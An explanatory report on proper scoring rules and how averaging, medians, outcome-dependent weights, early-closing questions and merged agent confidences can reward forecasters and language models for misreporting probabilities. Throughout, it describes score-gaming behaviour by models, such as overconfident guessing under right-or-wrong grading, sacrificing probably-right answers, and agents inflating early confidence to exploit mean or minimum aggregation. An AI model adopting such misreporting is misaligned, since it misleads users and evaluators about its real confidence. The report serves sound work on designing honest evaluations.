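# How the way scores are combined across tasks can reward a model for misreporting its probabilities

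## Beliefs, reports and scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by comparing the stated probability with what happened. The mathematics goes back at least to a 1956 result by McCarthy, and during the 1970s such formulas developed into a principled way to assess forecasts, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). AI developers now use them to test and train language models. Under some of these formulas, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability. But evaluators usually combine hundreds of scores into an average, a median, a win rate or a leaderboard rank, and a forecaster who wants the best combined result may do better by stating a different probability.

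Suppose a language model faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. For each one, the model's information supports a 70% chance of yes, and the information is good, so about 700 of the answers turn out to be yes. The evaluator grades every forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The comparison below shows how three different answers would score under three ways of combining the 1,000 scores.

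| Stated probability | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score | Questions won against a rival who states 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | none (all tied) |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.04 | about 700 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | about 700 |

The best answer is 70% if the evaluator averages the scores, but 100% if the evaluator takes the median, because the middle score falls among the 700 questions that came out yes and isn't affected by how large the errors are on the other 300. To beat the rival, any answer above 70% is enough. The questions and the Brier score are the same in all three cases.

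The model's *belief* is the probability that its information supports, whether or not the model states it (70% here). Its *report* is the probability it states. An *item score* is the grade for one report on one question, and an *aggregate* is the single number or rank that the evaluator computes from many item scores. *Misreporting* is a systematic gap between report and belief that improves the score. The lower rows of the table show the most common kind, *extremising*, which means reporting a probability nearer to 0 or 1 than the belief.

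### Proper and strictly proper scores

Write p for the belief, q for the report and S(q, y) for the item score when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. The score is *proper* if, for every p and every q,

p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≤ p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0).

The forecaster expects no report to score better than their actual belief. The score is *strictly proper* if every report q other than the belief p has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for forecasts of any kind of quantity, with the sign reversed so that higher scores are better.

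For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A misreport worsens the expected score by the square of its size. At a belief of 70%, stating 80% worsens it by 0.01 and stating 100% by 0.09, which accounts for the entire "mean" column above.

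The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of that expression in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the log score is also strictly proper. However, it penalizes errors very differently. Stating 90% on a belief of 70% lowers the expected score by about 0.15, while stating 100% lowers it without limit, because there is a 30% chance of taking the logarithm of zero.

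So two strictly proper scores can have the same best report but penalize other reports by different amounts. This matters because training always stops short of the optimum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), five training runs with the same model, news questions and optimizer produced different forecasters when each run used a different strictly proper reward (the Brier and log scores were among them).

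The difference between proper and strictly proper scores also matters in practice. Suppose a developer asks a model for an answer and a confidence, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model believes its answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p whatever confidence it states. Reporting p maximizes the expected reward, but so does reporting 99%, so the model has no incentive to be either honest or dishonest about its confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, class this reward as only weakly proper.

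### Calibration

An evaluator usually cannot see a belief, but can check whether stated probabilities match what happens. This match is called *calibration*. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard definition in 1982, using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days on which the forecaster says t. A much weaker version requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

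Two forecasters can be equally calibrated and still earn different scores. Suppose half of a set of questions have a 90% chance of yes and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell the two halves apart and says 90% and 50% is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.17. Strictly proper scores reward this extra knowledge, but a calibration check alone does not. The check is still the usual way to catch extremising. If a model's beliefs are calibrated and its reports are more extreme than its beliefs, its 90% forecasts will come true less than 90% of the time. Ignorance can produce the same pattern in honest reports, so poor calibration does not by itself prove misreporting.

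### Right-or-wrong grading

Scoring can fail to reward honesty in two ways. The item score may be improper, so that misreporting can raise the expected score on a single question. Or every item score may be strictly proper, but combining them may still reward misreporting, as taking the median did above. Improper item scores are the better-known problem. A common example is an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

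Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute some of language models' confident falsehoods to this kind of grading. "I don't know" always earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being correct earns more than 0 in expectation. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave "I don't know" no credit and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that on multiple-choice tests guessing scores better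 than abstaining even for a model with no information about the answer, while on open-ended questions the model needs some information for guessing to score better.

Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy that several national exams have used. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the preprint mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

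Such an exam only shows whether the belief is above or below t. But Tan and colleagues show that a weighted average of the exam's scores over all thresholds is a proper score for the full probability. For example, with weights 2(1 − t), a model that states confidence c receives 1 − (1 − c)² if its answer is correct and −c² if it is wrong. This equals one point for correctness minus the Brier score.

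The point for correctness is essential because the Brier score, though strictly proper for the stated probability, can distort the model's choice of answer when used alone as the reward. A model that is 70% sure of its answer then has an expected reward of −0.21 at best. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of nearly zero, its expected reward is almost exactly 0. The confidence is honest in both cases, but the model gets a higher expected reward by discarding an answer that is probably right. With the extra point, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. Tan and colleagues trained models under both kinds of reward and found that some of those trained on the exploitable kind learned to sacrifice selected questions.

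Benchmark designers have adopted part of the reform. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that cites Kalai and colleagues, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of products that answer from a company's documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which raises the confidence threshold to 80%.

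Headline rankings have changed less. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of an index that many people use to compare models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which never rewards abstention, counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Four other tests, which grade each attempt only as pass or fail, make up another 45%. On most of these questions, a developer can still gain more index score when its model guesses correctly than when it admits ignorance. That may be fair for coding tasks, since a patch that fails its tests is useless whether or not the model admits doubt, but a user would surely still want to know that the model was unsure.

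It is harder to say how much hallucination the grading causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai study, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the study names both inability and incentive as causes but does not separate them empirically. That seems right, because the proof establishes what a score-maximising test-taker would do, and a model that invents a birthday might be following that incentive or just be a poor judge of what it knows.

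### Misreporting without intention

A model can misreport its probabilities without understanding its scoring rule and scheming against it. The score in use can shape the model's reports in at least three ways without anyone intending it.

The most direct is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If overconfident answers score higher, the updates make overconfidence more likely. *KARL* (2026) reports this effect for abstention. Training on right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 often failed in the opposite direction, with models that abstained on every question. Early in training, many batches of sampled answers contained only mistakes and abstentions, so abstaining scored highest and the updates kept reinforcing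 it.

Training can also produce honest reports without any intent on the model's part. The usual loss in pretraining, cross-entropy, is the log score with its sign reversed, averaged over the training text. Kalai and colleagues observe that if some simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would lower this loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, so training tends to remove that sort of miscalibration. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The measurements cover one model from 2023 and do not isolate which part of the later training worsened calibration, but a decline is what one would expect when some other reward replaces the average of a strictly proper score.

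Developers choose among checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) by scoring reports the checkpoints have already made. In the example of the thousand questions, two checkpoints might have the same 70% belief, but one reports 70% and the other 95%. Their mean Brier scores would be 0.21 and about 0.27, and their median scores 0.09 and 0.0025. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the better median will keep the overconfident one, possibly without having looked at a single forecast.

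The same thing happens between models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that people are likely to keep using the forecasting systems that perform best. So a benchmark can affect which ways of reporting probabilities remain in use, even if it never enters any model's training data.

Telling a model the rule, by contrast, may do little. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated Kalai-style thresholds to 12 checkpoints of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often. Frontier models may follow the thresholds better.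 Moon reports that four of them abstained more as the threshold rose in Kalai and colleagues' own tests, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a policy of never answering.

### What a model's belief is, and how to estimate it

In this report, a model believes 70% on a yes-or-no question if, among questions for which it produces similar signals, about 70% have the answer yes. This definition describes the information in the model's signals and leaves open whether the model has anything like a human conviction.

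Moon's study tries several such signals. The simplest is stated confidence, which the experimenter requests after the answer. For another, P(True), the experimenter shows the model its earlier answer in a fresh conversation and asks whether it is correct. The experimenter then reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options. This method avoids relying on a number the model has learned to say, and in these models the stated numbers were nearly always close to the maximum.

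P(True) is still not a probability of being correct. When Moon used the raw figure to decide which questions to answer at a threshold of 0.75, the score was 0.65, lower than the 0.75 for always abstaining. The raw figure needs recalibration, in which the experimenter uses questions with known answers to fit a rising curve from P(True) to the observed rate of success. With curves fitted on questions from the same pool, a threshold of 0.5 led to answers on 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. This gives a usable estimate of belief, but the curves may transfer poorly to other sets of questions. Curves fitted on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied to another, PopQA, did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than never answering.

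Another check does not require an estimate of the model's belief. A model with a fixed belief about a question cannot decline to answer it at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, Moon's checkpoints made inconsistent choices of this kind on between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions. The stated threshold may have shifted the beliefs, or the decisions may have been noisy; Moon cannot rule out either. It is doubtful that the most inconsistent of these models has a single stable belief to misreport. Where a stable estimate does exist, a gap between it and the report is not enough to show misreporting. The gap must also improve the score, and whether it does depends on how scores are combined across tasks.

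## Averages and how their weights can change the best report

The simplest aggregate is a sum or an average of item scores. If the item score is strictly proper and the evaluator fixes the weight of every question in advance, a model does best by reporting its probabilities honestly. If a question counts for more under one outcome than the other, the model can do better by misreporting. Evaluators often create such weights by accident, for example by closing a question on the day the event happens.

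### Why fixed weights keep honesty optimal

Suppose a forecaster answers n questions, with beliefs p₁, …, pₙ and reports q₁, …, qₙ. Before anyone answers, the evaluator gives the questions positive weights c₁, …, cₙ. With outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, the total score is

T = c₁·S(q₁, y₁) + … + cₙ·S(qₙ, yₙ).

Expectation is linear, meaning that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so

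E[T] = c₁·E[S(q₁, y₁)] + … + cₙ·E[S(qₙ, yₙ)].

Each report affects only one term in the sum. Under a strictly proper score, the model gets the best expected score on that term only by reporting its actual belief, and multiplying the term by a constant positive weight doesn't change this. Reporting honestly on every question is therefore the only way to get the best expected total. An ordinary average is the case where every weight is 1/n.

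Honest reporting still gives the best expected total when outcomes are correlated, because expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent. Suppose an evaluator asks the same question ten times and the forecaster's belief is 70%. Reporting 70% each time gives a total Brier score of 0.9 if the answer is yes and 4.9 if it is no, or 2.1 in expectation. Ten unrelated questions with the same belief would also give 2.1 in expectation, though the actual total would usually be closer to it. Reporting 80% gives a worse expected total of 2.2 in both cases. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove the same result for an AI agent that restates its chance of success at every step of a task, where all the forecasts concern one final outcome.

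The weights can also be unequal. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting site Metaculus typically lowers the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with others. This adjustment isn't needed to encourage honest reporting, but it stops one event from deciding the ranking.

The proof assumes that the evaluator adds the item scores using weights fixed in advance, and that the forecaster answers every question on a list that doesn't depend on the answers. It also assumes that the forecaster maximizes its expected total score rather than, say, its chance of winning a prize for coming first.

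Ling and Manek show in *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions* that strictly proper scores can reward dishonesty when earlier answers determine later questions. Suppose a forecaster who reports 75% or more gets an easy question next, with an expected Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better), and one who reports less gets a hard question, with an expected score of 0.25. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting it honestly gives an expected total of 0.46, while reporting 75% gives about 0.26. Ling and Manek propose scores for the whole sequence that make honesty optimal.

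### Subtracting a reference forecast's score

Many leaderboards show how much better a forecaster did than a reference forecast, such as a market price or the crowd's median. Subtracting the reference's score changes the total but not the best report. With belief p, report q and reference forecast m, the expected difference between the two Brier scores is

[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(m − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (q − p)² − (m − p)².

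The term (m − p)² is outside the forecaster's control, so the belief remains the best report.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to test how well language models predict real events, uses this kind of subtraction. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that plain Brier scores stopped being a fair comparison once forecasters answered different sets of questions. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. Dominus (2026) gives an example in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions. The market scored 0.1003,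 so the adjusted score was −0.0173, where negative means better than the market.

Questions that the institute generates from datasets have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model with one difficulty term for each question and one skill term for each forecaster. A forecaster's own scores therefore affect the difficulty estimates. If n forecasters all answer every question, this multiplies the weight on each of a forecaster's own scores by 1 − 1/n, which leaves the best report unchanged. If the question sets only partly overlap, the weights are more complicated, but they still depend on who answered which questions and not on the outcomes. The leaderboard gives the market average and the dataset average equal weight, then applies a nonlinear rescaling into a "Brier Index" that raises separate problems.

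The subtraction can still favor some forecasters over others. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score on a question is 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher. A typical forecaster therefore looks better after answering many questions on which the market scores badly. This hardly affects the superforecasters, whose score only moves from −0.0173 to −0.0179 after correcting for their mix of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects more broadly that the adjustment has to extrapolate between superforecasters who answered one set of questions in 2024 and models that answered other questions later. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is correct. It affects how far to trust the ranking but doesn't change what a forecaster should report.

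The reference must also be outside the forecaster's control. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster could look better relative to the crowd by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts. Keeping useful information private is a milder way to get the same advantage.

Scoring a model against a reference forecast, unlike subtracting the reference's score, can change the best report. ForecastBench (2025) described scoring market questions against the crowd forecast until they resolved. Until then, a model does best by reporting what it expects the crowd forecast to be. If it believes the probability is 70% but expects the crowd to stay at 40%, it should report 40%. That incentive disappears only when the real outcome replaces the crowd forecast.

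### Weights that depend on the outcome

Suppose a question has weight w1 if the event happens and w0 if it doesn't. The expected Brier score is

p·w1·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·w0·q².

Its slope in q is zero when p·w1·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·w0·q, which gives the best report:

q* = p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0).

The same formula holds for every strictly proper score. Dividing the expected score by the constant p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0 gives the expected score on an ordinary question where the belief is q*. Because the score is strictly proper, the best report is then q*.

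| Belief | Best report if w1 is half of w0 | Best report if w1 is twice w0 | Best report if w1 is ten times w0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by w1/w0, so the best report moves toward the outcome with the larger weight, whatever the initial belief. This can make the report more extreme than the belief or less extreme, as when a belief of 90% becomes a report of 82%.

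The weight may also vary for reasons other than the outcome. In that case w1 and w0 are the average weights the forecaster expects if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the evaluator picks the weight by rolling a die, the two averages are equal and the best report doesn't change. But a weight that merely correlates with the outcome will distort the best report, even if nobody intended it to.

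This problem is well known in statistics. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cite a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan for the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The problem also arises in philosophy, because a person might reasonably care more about the accuracy of a belief if the world turns out one way than if it turns out another. Levinstein claims that no strictly proper, additive score meeting two further conditions can allow for this kind of preference. In response, Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, argues that a theory of rational belief based on accuracy can still accommodate it.

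### Questions that close early

Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within two days. Each day, the event has a 30% chance of happening if it hasn't happened yet. The forecaster reports a probability each morning, the question closes on the evening the event happens, and the evaluator averages the Brier scores over the days the question was open.

On the first morning, the probability of the event is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The first report's weight depends on when the question closes.

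| What happens | Probability | Weight of the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Event on day one | 0.30 | 1 |
| Event on day two | 0.21 | 1/2 |
| No event | 0.49 | 1/2 |

The products p·w1 and (1 − p)·w0 are 0.30 × 1 + 0.21 × 1/2 = 0.405 and 0.49 × 1/2 = 0.245. The best report on the first morning is therefore 0.405/(0.405 + 0.245), or about 62%, although the honest probability is 51%. On the second morning the weight is 1/2 whatever happens, so the honest 30% is best. Overstating the probability on the first morning improves the expected average from 0.234 to 0.226 (lower is better).

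Sempere and Lawsen proved that Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public forecasting site, had this flaw. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen, the question resolves as no after a year. The forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and then, correctly, 0. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and q has a weight of 1. If it doesn't, q has a weight of only 2/52. The expected score is

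0.1·(1 − q)² + 0.9·(2/52)·q²,

and the best report is 0.1/0.1346, or 74%, for a belief of 10%.

The exaggeration grows as the early window gets shorter relative to the question. If a two-year question has a 1% chance of closing with a yes after one day and otherwise resolves as no at the end, the best report for that day is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 instead of 0.01 for the belief.)

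There is less evidence about how much this affects real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show that the crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started very high and fell in roughly the way the flawed rule rewards. They don't think the forecasters did this on purpose. This example covers only one question, and the crowd may have overestimated the chance at first.

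Sempere and Lawsen raise a related worry about the research that made superforecasters famous. In a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, the Good Judgment team extremised its combined forecasts, moving them further from 50%, for example from 70% to 85% or from 30% to 15%. Early closing can make extremised forecasts look more accurate than they are. If an event has a 60% chance of happening during the first half of a question and no chance afterward, the best early report is 75%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published findings was small. The formula supports that guess, because early closing favors only the outcome that closes the question. If the event closes it, moving from 30% to 15% worsens the expected score.

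Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem and had pointed it out to IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. It also said that the private platform for its superforecasters uses a proper score.

The public site appears to have kept its rule. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, defines the score as the forecaster's average daily Brier score minus the crowd's median score, multiplied by the share of possible days the forecaster had an active forecast. Questions about events "before" a date generally close as soon as the event happens, and the FAQ doesn't mention counting the days that remain. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the forecaster's own score is still multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome.

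The remedy is to divide by the scheduled length of the question instead of its actual length. Each day then has a fixed weight, as if it were a separate question, and the fixed-weight proof applies. Metaculus does this by recording scores of zero from the day a question resolves until its scheduled close. Already in Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), the site announced a fix for how it treated early resolutions. (The terminology is confusing: Metaculus calls its method "truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the practice that causes the problem.)

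An older version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example using a form of log score where higher is better. Alex has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest report is 24% this week and 5% afterward. The table compares that report with one of 99% this week and 5% afterward.

| Days in the average | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for starting at 99% |
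|---|---|---|
| Only days before the question resolves | +36 | +68 |
| All scheduled days | +56 | +48 |

The best first report under the flawed average is 93%, according to the formula. A drawback of the fix is that a forecaster who correctly predicts an early event gets a surprisingly small score. Enough Metaculus users asked about this that the site added an FAQ entry.

Evaluators can also ask for a forecast of when the event will happen. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, study this for Australian weather and flood forecasts, such as when a river will pass its major flood level during the next seven days. The evaluator gives a Brier score to the forecast probability that the event has happened by each moment up to the deadline, then adds these scores with fixed weights. The total is a threshold-weighted continuous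 ranked probability score (CRPS). Moments after the event still count, so an early event doesn't give earlier reports extra weight. Taggart and colleagues prove that similar scores work for the median and other quantiles. None can work for the mean time to the event, because the mean depends on what happens after the deadline.

Even with a proper rule, forecasters may care less about scores that arrive late. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top 1% forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, about a question on antitrust lawsuits. A yes would soon bring many points, but a no could come only years later, when the forecaster would probably have stopped caring about points, so their own w0 was close to zero.

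A leaderboard that counts only resolved questions can create the same imbalance for everyone. One of ForecastBench's example questions asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. It can resolve as yes on any day before then, but as no only at the deadline. Among questions like this, a ranking based on the resolved ones gives extra weight to events that happened. In Dominus' data, 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026. The bias fades as the deadlines pass, but by then people may be comparing newer models.

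### Scoring only the events that happened

If an evaluator looks only at events that happened, w0 is zero and the best report is 100% for any belief above zero. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. The public often judges forecasters this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it without checking how many other crises those economists had predicted. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted.

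The problem affects single-number forecasts as well as probabilities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and compared three forecasters by mean squared error.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Predicts the predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

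The third forecaster has ten times the overall error of the best one but beats the others on the extreme cases. The largest outcomes are mostly those where the noise was also large and positive, so a forecaster who always guesses too high will seem to predict them well.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. This works well for checking calibration, but it isn't a safe way to choose which cases to score. If only forecasts above 50% count, a forecaster can keep a question out of the total by reporting 49%.

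An evaluator who cares most about extremes can emphasize them in advance. For a rainfall forecast, the CRPS adds up Brier scores for the probability that rainfall stays below each possible level, and the evaluator can give high levels more weight. These weights don't depend on how much rain falls, and dry days still count, so constantly predicting floods worsens a forecaster's score. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since provided one, using consistent scoring functions, the counterpart of proper scores for such forecasts.

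### Choosing which questions to answer

Forecasters who can skip questions can also improve their average by choosing which ones to answer. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16, which is what an honest forecaster expects on questions with a probability of 20% or 80%. Sempere and Lawsen's first theorem implies that this forecaster should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even when they know the probability exactly, because an honest report would have an expected score worse than 0.16. Between 40% and 60%, an honest report is certain to worsen the average, because even the more favorable outcome gives a score above 0.16.

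The honest report is still best on the questions the forecaster does answer, but the average now partly measures skill at finding easy questions. Averaging the difference from the crowd's score doesn't solve this. If the crowd gives 5% to something that a forecaster knows won't happen, reporting 0% beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this useful correction would lower their average.

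Good Judgment Open adds up the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's and gives skipped questions a zero, so even small improvements on the crowd help the forecaster. But this can reward copying. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if the site subtracts the average of the other forecasters' scores, reporting the average forecast is at least as good as skipping, even for someone who knows nothing about the topic. The crowd's forecast may be the best information the copier has, so copying it isn't necessarily misreporting. But copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to react to news, because the copied forecasts stay in the average after the facts change.

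According to Dominus, ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and enters 0.5 for any they skip. A skipped question then has a Brier score of 0.25, while an honest answer has an expected score of p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model believes. The expected score for an honest answer is lower by (p − 0.5)², so skipping never improves a model's expected score, and makes no difference only when p is exactly 50%.

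Filled-in answers can make a model's score much worse, though. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. For a model that believes an event is 95% likely, a missing answer raises the expected score from 0.0475 to 0.25. A model that missed 5% of its questions, all of this kind, would worsen its average by about 0.01, which is more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the market. A model might therefore rank low because its server failed. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling gaps with the crowd's median instead, which penalizes absent forecasters less but also rewards early forecasters less.

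### Merging an agent's probabilities before scoring

An AI agent working through a long task may state its probability of success after every step. Evaluators often combine these probabilities into a single number, such as their average or minimum, and compute one Brier score for that number. Averaging the reports before scoring them is different from averaging their scores, and it can reward the agent for misreporting its probabilities.

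Raghu and colleagues show this with a two-step task. At the first step, the agent puts the probability of success at 50%. At the second, it has learned more and is equally likely to put the probability at 70% or 30%. The best single number to submit for scoring is the agent's final probability.

If the evaluator takes the mean, honest reports give 60% or 40%, which is always 10 percentage points away from the correct 70% or 30%. The agent does better by reporting 50% and then exaggerating to 90% or 10%, which offsets the outdated first report and makes the mean exactly 70% or 30%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.01.

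If the evaluator takes the minimum of the agent's reports, honest reporting gives 50% when the agent's final belief is 70%, and 30% when it is 30%. The agent does better by reporting 100% at the first step, when its real chance is 50%, and its honest belief at the second. The minimum then always equals the final belief, which improves the expected score by 0.04 when that belief is 70% and changes nothing when it is 30%. A user who relied on the first report to decide whether to supervise the agent would be badly misled.

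Scoring only the last report avoids rewarding dishonesty, but it also removes any reason to be honest in earlier reports, since they don't affect the score.

Raghu and colleagues' alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, scores each report separately against the final outcome and adds the scores using fixed positive weights. The default weights emphasize early steps. For a four-step task, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In one experiment, Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of the open model Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents. The raw confidence was clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. Recalibration improved the log-score version of their measure by 5.67 but hardly changed AUROC, which measures only whether successful runs tend to get higher confidence than failed ones. The recalibrated confidence scored just 0.008 better than always stating the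 average success rate, so it was better calibrated but still not very informative.

Raghu and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 over each run's length, and note that their theorem applies within each fixed length. But runs can differ in length, and an agent usually doesn't know at the start how long its run will be. Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones use up a budget of 30. The first report then has a weight of 2/11 in a success and 2/31 in a failure, so an agent that believes its chance of success is 50% does best by first reporting 74%. This is the early-closing problem again, and basing the weights on the step budget instead of the actual length would fix it.

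Runs that hit the step limit cause a further difficulty because nobody sees whether they would have succeeded. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analyzed hit the limit. If the evaluator counts such runs as failures, the best report is the probability of succeeding within the limit. An agent with a 60% chance of eventual success but only a 30% chance of succeeding within the limit should report 30%. That number may suit some developers, as long as they don't mistake it for the chance of eventual success.

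Leaving out interrupted runs can distort reports in the other direction. If 80% of would-be successes finish in time but only 40% of would-be failures do, w1 is twice w0, and a model that believes it has a 50% chance of success scores best by reporting 67%. Raghu and colleagues' exact method keeps the interrupted runs and scores their reports against a mixture of success and failure, weighted by the probability of eventual success at the point of interruption. Honesty is then optimal if the interruption itself reveals nothing more about the outcome, as with a fixed step limit. The evaluator has to estimate the probability of eventual success, for instance by letting many copies of the run continue past the limit.

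## Medians and trimmed means across items

A median or a trimmed mean can reward misreporting even if the evaluator never decides to weight one outcome more than the other. The evaluator sorts the item scores, then keeps only the middle for a median or drops a fixed share from each end for a trimmed mean. Which scores land at the ends depends on how the questions turned out, so the weight each score gets also depends on the outcomes.

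Published discussions mostly just warn against using the median. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the guide to a software package for scoring epidemic forecasts, notes that the median of several proper scores is usually not proper and may tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs, but it gives no proof or formula. The documentation for the package, epiforecasts' *scoringutils*, recommends the mean for the same reason. The formulas below for the best report are original calculations, although one theorem from decision theory comes close to them.

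### The median over many questions

In the opening example of 1,000 questions, reporting 100% instead of the believed 70% improved the median Brier score from 0.09 to 0 but worsened the mean from 0.21 to 0.30. The same problem occurs at other levels of belief.

Any forecaster who reports only 0% or 100% gets a perfect median as soon as they are right more than half the time.

| Forecaster | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
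|---|---|---|
| Always certain, right 55% of the time | 0.45 | 0 |
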